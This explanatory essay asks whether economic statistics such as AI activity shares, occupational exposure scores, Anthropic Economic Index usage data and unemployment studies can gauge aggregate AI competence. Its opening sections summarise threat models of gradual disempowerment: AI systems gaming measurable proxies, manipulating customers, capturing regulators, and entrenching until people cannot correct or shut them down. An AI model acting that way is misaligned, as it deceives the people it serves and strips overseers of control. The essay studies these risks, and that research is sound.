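# Economy-level indicators of AI activity as measures of aggregate AI competence

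## Why look at the economy to judge what AI systems can do together?

Economy-level indicators of AI activity are statistics about the part AI systems play in the work, trade, decisions or output of a whole firm, sector or economy. Examples include the share of new software that AI writes and the share of a company's purchases that AI makes. Most people who consult these figures want to know about jobs or productivity, but researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI also use them. In some of the catastrophes they describe, a great many AI systems, none of them superhuman, take over work and decisions until people have lost their influence over the result. The quantity to watch in such a slow-failure scenario is aggregate AI competence, or what all deployed AI systems can accomplish together, with the tools and institutions around them.

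An imaginary wholesaler of kitchen goods uses three AI systems. One watches the stock and orders from suppliers. Another, from a different vendor, sets the prices. The third writes and repairs the software that supplies the other two with figures. None of them is remarkable, but each vendor can show a decent score on a test of its own product, because the forecasts are close, the prices raise the margin, and the code runs. Such tests are single-model benchmarks, which score one AI model, with its tools, on a fixed set of tasks.

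Now the coding system changes the stock record to count single items instead of cases of twelve. The new code passes every check. The purchasing system finds 480 in the record, treats it as 480 cases when the warehouse holds 40, and stops ordering. The pricing system reads the number the same way and cuts prices to clear a surplus that does not exist. The shelves are soon empty, though each system did the job its vendor had tested. The manager may even have taken the agreement between two separate systems as confirmation of the surplus. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that when a group of similar AI agents (systems that take a series of actions with tools towards a goal) share a failure, it can be indistinguishable from real agreement.

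The vendors' tests would also miss success. Suppose the wholesaler fills its orders and makes money for two years with no people working in purchasing, pricing or software. Then the AI systems, together with the supplier contracts, the bank account and the warehouse staff, can do something that none of them can do alone, and the evidence is in the firm's books.

### Three accounts of slow failure

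What we should measure depends on where we think the danger lies. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) examines a worry about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, and that make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. These are properties of individual systems, so testing systems one at a time is a sensible way to look for them, but it is a much worse way to look for the conditions in the three accounts that follow.

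The earliest is the first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, begins by contrasting persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob find out whether he *should* vote for her. Someone can persuade Bob by trying many approaches and keeping the ones that work, but can't help him in this way because no measure quickly shows whether the help has succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it strengthens the pursuit of goals that are easy to measure. For example, it helps more with reducing reported crimes than actual crimes, and more with increasing wealth on paper than effective control of resources.

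People respond by building proxies for what they care about, and these work for a while before they stop tracking the things people care about. Companies earn their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors still own shares, but their advisers persuade them that they have had an effect on the world. Reformers patch each problem until the patching itself becomes too hard for human reasoning, and then they hand that over to trial and error too. A state that slows this process falls behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for some time, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The second part of the post describes a different scenario, in which systems seek influence and then break down all at once. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano spoke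 of having made "some collective system much more powerful than humans", with changes that people eventually cannot roll back.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the story of a "production web". It starts with management software that analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it manage staff directly. Firms that hold back fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities increasingly trade with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Within a few years, software and robots replace all human workers at most of these firms. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. By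 the time people are certain that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms too heavily to stop them, and eventually the farmland, drinking water or oxygen runs out.

Critch then retells the story twice, with the same ending. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In the other, banks automate themselves, whereas in the original, firms abandon the banks for digital currencies. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person is distracted, the others carry on, and it hardly matters who is in front. Similarly, competitive pressure to produce keeps the web on course, and Critch argues that aligning or shutting down particular systems or companies will not be enough to avert the result. He does not say so, but if the outcome does not depend on which system takes which step, a score for any one system cannot show how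 near the outcome is.

The most developed of the three accounts comes from Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025), who gave the scenario its usual name, gradual disempowerment, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML under the title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought, so whoever runs them has to keep people alive, able and reasonably content. AI removes that need. A government funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has much less reason to give its citizens a say than one funded by taxes on their work. Anyone who resists loses ground to those who do not, and the trouble spreads from one domain to the next because companies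 that gain from replacing people will spend some of the gain on changing policy and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues claim that even an incremental increase in AI capabilities, with no coordinated power-seeking by the machines, is enough to create a substantial risk. Their argument still relies on machines eventually outcompeting people in almost all of society's functions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from the Czech Academy of Sciences, summarises the scenario as one in which AI becomes more capable than human experts across many connected domains. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with Kulveit and colleagues almost entirely, and he too assumes that AI's lead over people keeps growing. The claim therefore doesn't show that today's modest systems are together capable enough to create this risk. It does imply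 that the risk could arise without a sudden jump in capabilities to serve as a warning, which is a good reason to want a quarterly statistic.

### Five abilities

The three texts describe outcomes more than requirements, but their stories imply five things that AI systems must be able to do together for those outcomes to occur.

1. Breadth across tasks. Between them, the systems have to cover most of the work a society needs. As long as one essential job still takes people, those people can withhold it. Mowshowitz puts this lever near the centre of the argument: the public's hold on its rulers includes the option to "not be around to do the work". No single system has to be broad, any more than the wholesaler's pricing software has to write code.
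2. Reliability over long runs. The work has to keep coming out right over months of operation, including on bad days.
3. Coordination with other systems and with people. Systems must hand work to one another, agree on terms, and notice when the other side has misunderstood.
4. A cost advantage over human workers. This means the cost of an acceptable result, with checking and repairs included. It is what makes adoption spread without anyone ordering it.
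5. Operation without human input. The systems carry on when nobody answers their questions, approves their steps or restarts them. A system can be very dependable and lack this ability, if it depends on a technician who resets it each morning.

The accounts lean on these to very different degrees.

| Ability | Christiano, Part I | Critch | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Breadth | Needed: business, investment, policing and law-making | Needed: nearly every industry, physical production included | Needed: almost all functions, even companionship |
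| 2. Reliability | Unstated; quick success at measurable goals does most of the work | Unstated, though a web that sustains itself for years presupposes it | Unstated in the core claim; a part of being "competitive" |
| 3. Coordination | No agreement needed; millions of optimisers block reform by their combined effect | Needed: fast negotiation and trade between firms | Everyday dealings implied; joint power-seeking expressly unnecessary |
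| 4. Cost advantage | Implicit: whoever slows down falls behind | Needed: quicker and cheaper than people | Needed, under the name of competitiveness |
| 5. No human input | Unnecessary for most of the story; people keep their posts and lose their grip | Needed in the strongest form | Displacement of people stated; autonomy from owners left implicit |

Reliability is the least specified of the requirements, and it may be the hardest to meet. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so about 90% of the time. Real systems can do better than this because they can notice and repair mistakes, or worse because mistakes come in clusters. People who test single models partly measure reliability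 with the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. But multiplying the scores of three systems doesn't give the score of a firm, because the systems' failures aren't independent. The wholesaler's purchasing and pricing systems failed together for the same reason, though on another day one might have caught the other's mistake.

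"Operation without human input" also needs a careful definition. Critch's web runs "with no input from companies outside the web" while people still work inside it, and the firms replace those people only later. Kulveit and colleagues write of displacing human participation, but a machine can displace workers and still take orders from an owner. Mowshowitz noticed this gap and added an assumption he does not find explicitly in their argument, that people will increasingly set AI systems up to act on their own because this is more efficient, and that those who refuse will lose.

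The level of aggregate competence at which slow failure becomes possible therefore depends on the version of the scenario. Christiano's version requires the least. AI systems need only be very good at hitting measurable targets in many institutions at once, and people can still be working in those institutions. Critch's version requires an entire industrial economy that can supply and repair itself. Data could show that the world had met Christiano's requirement while it was still decades from meeting Critch's.

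### Competence, reliance and influence

Competence is what the systems can do. Reliance is how far people depend on them, both in how much work passes through them and in how hard it would be to take that work back. Influence is the power to decide what happens and to change it. Discussions of slow failure move between the three without distinguishing them, and the wholesaler shows why that is a mistake. Its owner might keep three excellent systems on trial and use none of them, which is competence without reliance. She might dismiss her buyers and then find that the purchasing system is poor, but she would still be relying on it. Or she might depend on good systems for everything and still keep her influence, because she could drop a product line tomorrow if she wanted to.

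The best objections to the slow-failure accounts concern the links between these three. Jedlička disputes the step from competence to reliance. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse and omit feedback that slows the process, such as people organising against a technology, countries adopting it at different speeds, and individuals recoiling from what others press on them. Given how earlier technologies fared, he finds it implausible that societies would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. If he is right, very capable systems could exist for a long time without the dependence that the scenarios predict.

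*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that people could rely on AI without losing influence. They might do almost none of the work and make almost none of the decisions, yet still own the capital, collect the income from it and tax whatever the machines earn. According to the notes, the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not pursue what its owners want, or end with a few people holding power over everyone else. The notes include a guess that versions in which all humans lose out despite solved alignment are ten times less likely than either. They also make the fair objection that the argument never explains concretely how a handful of heads of state and company chiefs would lose power.

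People can keep legal control of a company and still find it too expensive to overrule its AI systems. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes how this might happen. The first firms to adopt AI succeed, and their competitors follow. Later, a board that still has all its legal powers tries to change course against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the systems had the better strategy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to disempowerment, but also that people can keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

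Neither objection is about competence. AI systems could have all five abilities without causing the catastrophe, because people resisted or because owners stayed in charge. Evidence that AI systems have these abilities is therefore evidence that one condition of the scenarios holds, not a forecast that they will happen. Influence needs separate evidence. For instance, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched real conversations with AI assistants for signs of disempowerment and found, among other things, people who appeared to follow AI-written scripts for personal decisions word for word. A count of users would not have revealed this. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly criticizes adoption figures in general for not separating uses of AI that strengthen people from uses that weaken them.

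### What goes into an indicator

Most of these figures are activity shares, meaning the activity done by AI divided by all activity of that kind. Whoever compiles such a figure has choices to make about both the numerator and the denominator.

Say the wholesaler sends out 1,000 purchase orders in a month. The AI system places 900 of them, at an average of £200, and people place the other 100, at an average of £9,000. The AI share is 90% by number of orders, but only about 17% by value (£180,000 out of £1,080,000). If a manager approves 300 of the system's orders before they go out, and only unapproved orders count as AI's own, the share by number drops to 60%. If the system starts to split each of its orders into two smaller ones, the original 90% share rises to almost 95%, although the firm buys exactly what it bought before. All of these numbers are correct, so readers learn very little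 from a headline that quotes one of them without its definition.

Even a well-defined activity share is only a proxy for competence, because it measures reliance on AI systems. Inferring competence from reliance requires assuming that firms do not keep paying for systems that do the job badly. Where that holds, lasting reliance gives a rough lower bound on all five abilities at once, tested under working conditions by people with money at stake. It never gives an upper bound, because the numerator excludes unused capability, which is whatever AI systems can already do but nobody has deployed them to do. The assumption is weak when a product is new or sold below cost, and weaker still when the firm has dismissed everyone who could have judged the work.

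Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking three economic quantities: the AI share of GDP, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems; and the amount AI systems spend without human supervision. 80,000 Hours explains that metrics like these are meant to track human and AI influence over the economy, alongside similar metrics for culture and politics. Kulveit and colleagues did not intend the economic metrics to be used as measures of competence.

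The three indicators differ in how well they measure aggregate AI competence. An AI share of GDP would indicate breadth and cost advantage, but it is hard to compute while the income from AI reaches its owners as ordinary capital income. The fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI requires definitions of "major" and "mainly", and a firm that wanted to look modern or cautious could bend either one. Unsupervised spending comes closest to measuring one of the five abilities, operation without human input, but it is a sum of money, and someone has to choose what total to compare it with. A billion dollars is a large share of what companies spend on online advertising in a small country but a tiny fraction of world trade. Mowshowitz objects to the whole programme by asking what anyone would do if the measurements revealed a problem. That is a fair question about remedies, but it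 leaves open whether the measurements would work.

A more awkward difficulty is that the economic data become unreliable in two of the scenarios. In Christiano's story, the appearance of prosperity is one of the easily measured goals that the machines optimise, so we would expect good figures whether or not the prosperity was real. In Critch's original version, the automated firms stop using human currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. An indicator based on sales or payments might therefore work best early on and become less reliable just as the process it tracks becomes dangerous.

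Besides the three proposals there are figures that economists, companies and statistical offices already collect or could collect. They fall into a few families.

- Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI is judged able to speed up or perform. Observed exposure corrects it with records of what people in fact use AI for.
- Usage records come from AI companies, which often sort their customers' requests into automation, where the person hands over the task, and augmentation, where the person works through it with the AI.
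- Shares of code and office work count what AI produces, or compare agent-hours, the hours that AI agents spend working, with the hours of employees.
- Shares of purchases, trades and decisions count the choices that AI systems make with other people's money or authority.
- Output measures try to find AI's contribution in GDP or productivity.
- Investment and adoption figures record the money going into AI and the number of firms that use it. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) combines several of these with data on robots, energy demand and shifts in employment, and disclaims any estimate of AI's causal effect on GDP or jobs. They are the easiest figures to find, and they reveal the least about what the systems accomplish once a firm has paid for them.

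## Does occupational exposure measure what AI can do?

Exposure is the only family of indicators on that list that could capture unused capability, because raters can mark a task as exposed before any firm has used AI to do it. If the scores are accurate, they measure breadth, the first of the five abilities. Their accuracy depends on who rates the tasks and what question the raters answer.

### From tasks to a score

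Most exposure research starts from O\*NET, a database of American occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It describes each occupation as a list of tasks. The best-known scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, who worked with a version that had 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. One task of a gambling cage worker, for example, is to cash checks and process credit card advances. People, and separately the language model GPT-4, put the tasks into classes:

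- E0 (no exposure): a language model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1 (direct exposure): a language model on its own, used through something like ChatGPT, cuts the time by at least half at equal quality.
- E2 (exposure with added software): the model alone falls short of that, but software that someone could build on top of it would get there.

Equal quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Raters also had a separate label for tasks that need image capabilities, but the paper counts those tasks as E2.

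An occupation's score is an average over its tasks. Eloundou and colleagues calculate it in three ways, because it is unclear how much credit to give software that nobody has built. For example, an occupation might have 20 equally weighted tasks, of which 3 are E1, 8 are E2 and 9 are E0.

| Score | What counts | The 20-task occupation | Average occupation, human raters | Average occupation, GPT-4 |
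|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | E1 | 3/20 = 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| β | E1 + 0.5·E2 | (3 + 4)/20 = 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| ζ | E1 + E2 | (3 + 8)/20 = 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The raters judged how much faster a worker gets with AI, so the 0.55 doesn't mean that AI can do 55% of the job. If the 20 tasks take equal time and AI exactly halves the time needed for the 11 exposed ones, the worker saves 27.5% of the day. A contract that a lawyer corrects in half an hour, instead of writing it in an hour, gets the same E1 rating as a task that AI can do alone. Exposure therefore doesn't measure whether AI can operate without human input, as the strongest form of Critch's scenario requires.

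### The 2023 results

Eloundou and colleagues judged the language models of early 2023, so their results are now out of date. They estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks in the jobs of about 80% of US workers, and at least half of the tasks in the jobs of about 19%. A language model alone could substantially speed up about 15% of all tasks. With added software, the share rose to between 47% and 56%.

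The 19% depends heavily on the half weight in β. On the human raters' labels, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed with no weight on E2, and up to 49% had half or more exposed once added software and other generative models were counted. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, used GPT-4's labels and varied the weight on E2 from 0 to 1. The number of Americans in occupations scoring above 0.5 rose from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, with 36.2 million at the usual half weight. They point out that no data can settle which weight is right. The weight reflects how much credit someone wants to give today for integrations that don't exist yet.

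### How far can we trust the raters?

People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 in 80.8% of cases, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each labeled only about 15% of tasks E1. The correlation between their E1 labels was just 0.22. For β it was 0.59, and Eloundou and colleagues report high agreement when they average over whole occupations. GPT-4's labels also changed with the wording of the instructions, and its E1 labels under two versions of the rubric had a correlation of 0.61.

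The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its human ratings. The raters were the authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, and annotators who had reviewed GPT outputs for the company. They knew language models well but mostly did not know the jobs. Some results look odd, such as the fairly high exposure of barbers, which the paper attributes to the measure ignoring how important each task is to the job.

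More recent ratings have not settled whether occupational exposure measures what AI can do. Mouchel and colleagues updated a rubric to cover a system that can browse the web and operate office software, then had seven open-weight language models use it to rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks twice. In one run, the models got only the task, the occupation and the rubric. In the other, they also got news and research passages, facts about working conditions, and an instruction to break the task into parts and judge it by the part that takes the most time.

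The average task score was 0.465 in the first run and 0.311 in the second, compared with 0.348 for GPT-4's labels from 2023. If these scores measured capability, AI would have become either a third more capable in three years or slightly less capable, depending on the prompt. AI systems improved over that period, so the fall in the second run must come from how exposure was measured. Nearly all of the fall was in the classes that need added software or vision. GPT-4 had put 41.4% of tasks in those classes, while the models given the extra material put only 12% to 24% there, although six of the seven assigned more E1 labels than GPT-4 had. Scores for individual jobs also changed substantially. In a version that was also adjusted to usage data, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

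Occupational exposure ratings have a serious problem for tracking aggregate AI competence over time. The series can't change when AI improves unless someone repeats the ratings, and even then, any difference may come from the rubric rather than from better AI.

### Other ways to build a score

According to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), Felten, Raj and Seamans linked published advances in AI to the abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation. They therefore score a job by the abilities it requires rather than by its tasks.

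*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) scores skills and weights them by wages. It compares more than 13,000 AI tools with more than 32,000 human skills, and counts a skill as automatable if language models can use existing tools to perform the relevant tasks. On this basis, 11.7% of US wage value, or about $1.2 trillion, is within AI's technical reach, compared with 2.2% in the computing and technology jobs where adoption is already visible. The paper presents the index as a maximum, because a skill counts even if AI has shown the capability in only one context.

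These measures mostly agree on which jobs are exposed. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between a language-model exposure score and the measure of Felten et al. The index in *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) correlates at 0.75 to 0.80 with other measures of exposure to generative AI. Correlations with indices that predate language models are weaker, and *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) reports negative correlations with three of those older indices.

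The measures can easily agree on the ranking of occupations, though. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) found that a single dimension, "general cognitive AI relevance", explained 62% of the variance across 11 such indices. Someone who knew only that AI works with text could probably reproduce much of the ranking by separating desk jobs from manual ones. The measures differ much more on the level of exposure, with estimates of 11.7% of wage value, 15% of tasks and about half of all tasks. Their denominators and definitions differ, but the level is what matters for slow failure.

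An E1 label is a reasonably well-defined opinion about competence, but it concerns a person and a model working together. An E2 label is a forecast, because the software need not exist. β, which the main employment studies use, adds the two in a fixed proportion. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) goes further toward forecasting by scoring how feasible it would be to train AI on a job's tasks by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Firefighters, whose α of 0.11 is just above the median, score very low on this measure. Neither Eloundou and colleagues nor Mouchel and colleagues tested how well a model did the tasks.

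### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic (2026) replaced some of the opinion with behaviour. Their usage data come from the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches requests to the company's model Claude with O\*NET tasks. The observed exposure of a task is a product of three factors:

observed exposure = *U* × *F* × *a*

*U* is 1 if the data contain at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for the task, and 0 otherwise. *F* is 1 if the task is rated as feasible for AI, with or without added software, in Eloundou and colleagues' data, and 0 otherwise. The last factor, *a*, runs from 0.5 for pure augmentation to 1 for full automation. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

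Suppose that five of the 11 exposed tasks in the 20-task occupation pass the usage threshold, and that people use AI to automate two of them and to augment their work on the other three. Observed exposure is then (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5)/20 = 0.175, half the occupation's β.

Measured exposure is often well below what AI could do. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers had 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, had zero coverage.

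The gap between rated exposure and observed use is poor evidence for Massenkoff and McCrory's conclusion that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability, though the conclusion may be true. One of their examples is authorising drug refills, which has a β of 1 although they have never observed Claude doing it. The gap would be the same size whether the law prevents this use, the pharmacy lacks the software, the pharmacist uses another company's product, or the raters were wrong. The capability exists but is unused in the first two cases, is in use in the third, and may not exist in the fourth.

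Observed exposure also depends on the raters more than its name suggests. If a task is labeled E0 in the 2023 ratings, *F* is zero, and no amount of use can raise the score. This has mattered little so far, because E0 tasks account for only 3% of Claude usage, while E1 tasks account for 68%. But if AI systems became good at work that everyone thought was beyond them in 2023, the measure would miss it, and someone worried about slow failure would want to know about that development most.

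E1 tasks get most of the traffic, but β poorly predicts whether a feasible task gets any appreciable use. Mouchel and colleagues looked only at tasks that the 2023 labels mark as feasible. Given one task that passes the usage threshold and one that doesn't, β ranks the used task higher about 54% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance. Their own ratings rank it higher 64% to 67% of the time.

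Even a perfect usage record would still measure reliance, as activity shares do.

### Tests against employment

If AI can do much of some people's work, that should eventually affect their job prospects. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with zero exposure. They used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. The gap had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, and they estimate that their method would have detected a change of about one percentage point.

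McCrory repeated the analysis with newer data in July 2026 and again found no relative deterioration for workers in jobs with many tasks that people use Claude to automate, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive had predicted something much worse. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports a similar result using the exposure measure developed by Felten and his co-authors. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. The choice of measure does not seem to explain these findings, since Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, tried five measures from four papers and got similar results from all of them.

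The newest study contradicts this. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary published on 9 November 2026, shows that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing their jobs any faster.

Studies agree more about hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026. It finds no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Most of the difference comes from reduced hiring, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. Massenkoff and McCrory found a barely statistically significant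 14% drop in the rate at which young workers start jobs in exposed occupations. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) finds larger declines in job-finding and job-switching among workers with high exposure and adoption.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in new graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they added people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. If young people are finding it harder to get hired, we might expect to see it in this group.

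Labor market trends in exposed occupations are limited evidence of AI competence. AI that makes workers more productive can lead employers to want fewer or more of them, depending on how much extra output customers will buy. Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to language models. They had higher employment growth from 2005 to 2023, according to RAND's *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S.* (2026). In one of the studies that Brookings reviews, a more recent fall in job postings for exposed occupations began in 2022, before ChatGPT. In Sweden, registered unemployment rose by 47% in the most exposed white-collar jobs and 10% in moderately exposed ones, but an economic downturn and monetary tightening came at the same time, according to Social Europe's *Sweden's White-Collar Workers Now Bear the Brunt of Unemployment*.

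In the payroll data, young people's employment declines mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and it is flat or rising where they use AI as a complement. This is the most suggestive detail because employers would be unlikely to do without junior staff for long if AI did the junior work badly. But the overall pattern weakens when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education, and they describe their findings as early indicators without claiming that AI is the cause.

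### Do the tasks add up to a job?

All the occupation scores above are averages of some kind. An average makes sense if tasks are independent, meaning that AI's help with one task is worth the same whatever happens to the others. Eloundou and colleagues concede that if jobs don't really break down into tasks in this way, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) warns that the share of exposed steps can mislead when the steps depend on one another, because their arrangement also affects what a firm gains from automation. In the 20-task occupation, the 11 exposed tasks might come one after another, so that a person hands over the work once and checks it once, or the nine other tasks might split them into ten separate runs, with ten handovers and ten checks. The exposed share, ζ, is 0.55 in both cases. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review, concludes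 from this line of work that scores that treat tasks as independent will be systematically wrong about which jobs are at risk.

The weakest part may also limit the whole, which economists call O-ring production, after the failed seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) applies such a bottleneck rule to the steps within a task. If AI scores 0.9 on three steps and 0.1 on the fourth, the average is 0.7, but under a strict bottleneck rule the task scores 0.1. The index then averages tasks into occupations, which brings back the original assumption at the occupation level.

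Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, conclude that demand for labour falls as the average exposure of a worker's tasks rises, though Massenkoff and McCrory note that it also matters whether the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. If jobs are closer to the O-ring model, employment might not respond until AI has some part in every task. McCrory says that no O\*NET occupation has yet had all its tasks handled by Claude. Under the O-ring model, we would therefore expect flat unemployment even if AI did most tasks very well.

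The same difficulty arises for a firm as for a job. Raters would probably mark all the work of the wholesaler's three AI systems as exposed, but a rater who rates O\*NET tasks one at a time cannot record a miscommunication between the systems.

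## What do AI companies' usage records show?

Companies that sell AI can see what people ask it to do and, to some extent, whether it succeeded. Unlike exposure ratings, their records are therefore evidence about reliability. The main example is the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic has published in several editions since February 2025 and which is the source of the usage data in observed exposure.

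### From a conversation to a statistic

For the January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) took a random sample of one million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and another million records from its API, through which businesses connect Claude to their own software. Both samples came from one week in November 2025. Each chat record is a whole conversation, while each API record is a single request and its reply, because nothing links API requests to earlier ones.

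Claude then reads the anonymised transcripts and answers fixed questions about each. It picks the O\*NET task that the conversation resembles, and it assigns one of five modes of interaction:

- Directive: the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.
- Feedback loop: the user hands over a task and gives Claude feedback as needed.
- Task iteration: the user and Claude work through the task together.
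- Learning: the user asks for information or an explanation.
- Validation: the user asks for comments on their own work.

The first two count as automation and the other three as augmentation. To protect privacy, Anthropic drops any group of records, such as one task in one country, with fewer than 15 conversations and five accounts. The design comes from a 2025 paper by Handa and co-authors and from Clio, a privacy-preserving analysis system, according to the documentation of *aieconindex*, a software package for working with the data.

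O\*NET describes paid work, but only 46% of the chat sample was work. Another 35% was personal and 19% was coursework, and these conversations are also assigned O\*NET tasks. Educational instruction was the second-largest category in chat, at 15% of conversations, but it includes students asking for help with essays. Its share can therefore rise even if teachers hand no work over to AI.

### Are people delegating more?

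The table follows the Index across four samples. "Top ten" is the share of records that belong to the ten most common O\*NET tasks.

| Data from | Automation, chat | Automation, API | Top ten, chat | Top ten, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | – | 21% | – |
| August 2025 | 49% | 77% | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 45% | about 75% | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | augmentation up slightly | down sharply | 19% | 33% |

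The API figure for August comes from the September 2025 edition (Anthropic, 2025), and the February row comes from *Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026). The main text of the June 2026 edition has no overall figure for any of these columns. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's page for the Index still listed 26 June as the date of its last update.

In August 2025, automation overtook augmentation in Claude chats by 49% to 47%, and better models seemed to be leading people to hand over whole tasks. By November, augmentation was ahead again by 52% to 45%. People may have changed their minds about what Claude could do, but Anthropic had also changed the model that assigns the labels, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says that such changes tend to have modest effects, but automation's four-point fall is small enough that the new labeling model could explain it. Even the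 figures for January 2025 have changed since publication. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) quoted 43% automation and 57% augmentation from the index's first edition, whereas the January 2026 edition has 41% and 56%, with the remainder fitting neither label.

Both series can also change when work moves between products, even if nobody delegates more or less. Suppose there are 1,000 chat records, 45% of them automated, and 1,000 API records, 75% of them automated. If 200 collaborative chats about coding move to the API and remain collaborative, automation rises to 56% in chat (450 of 800) and falls to 62.5% in the API (750 of 1,200), while the overall share stays at 60%. Coding has been moving from chat to the API, though not as neatly as in this example. Much of it arrives through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which splits a job into many small requests that the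 classifier labels as separate tasks. The sharp fall in API automation in February could mean that customers delegated less, or that the sample contained more fragments of long jobs.

The June 2026 edition has better evidence on delegation because it compares products directly. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, an agent product that the edition groups with chat. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they wanted the same kind of output. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code users tend to choose stronger models, but a gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations that used Sonnet. If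 people give the same model more freedom in one product than in another, the amount of freedom they give it does not directly measure its competence.

Users who had signed up at least six months earlier worked with Claude more iteratively and gave it fewer directive tasks than newer users, according to the March edition. Anthropic had earlier suspected that experience would lead users to delegate more. Countries with heavier use per person also automate less. A falling automation share might therefore accompany more skilled use of better systems, so it is hard to use as a warning sign of slow failure.

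Conversations differ in size as much as the wholesaler's purchase orders do, so a 45% automation share also doesn't mean that 45% of the work is automated. Suppose the wholesaler's staff work through 90 small questions with Claude, each of which would have taken five minutes without it, and hand over 10 jobs that would each have taken eight hours. Automation is then 10% of the conversations but 91% of the human working time they replace (80 of 87.5 hours).

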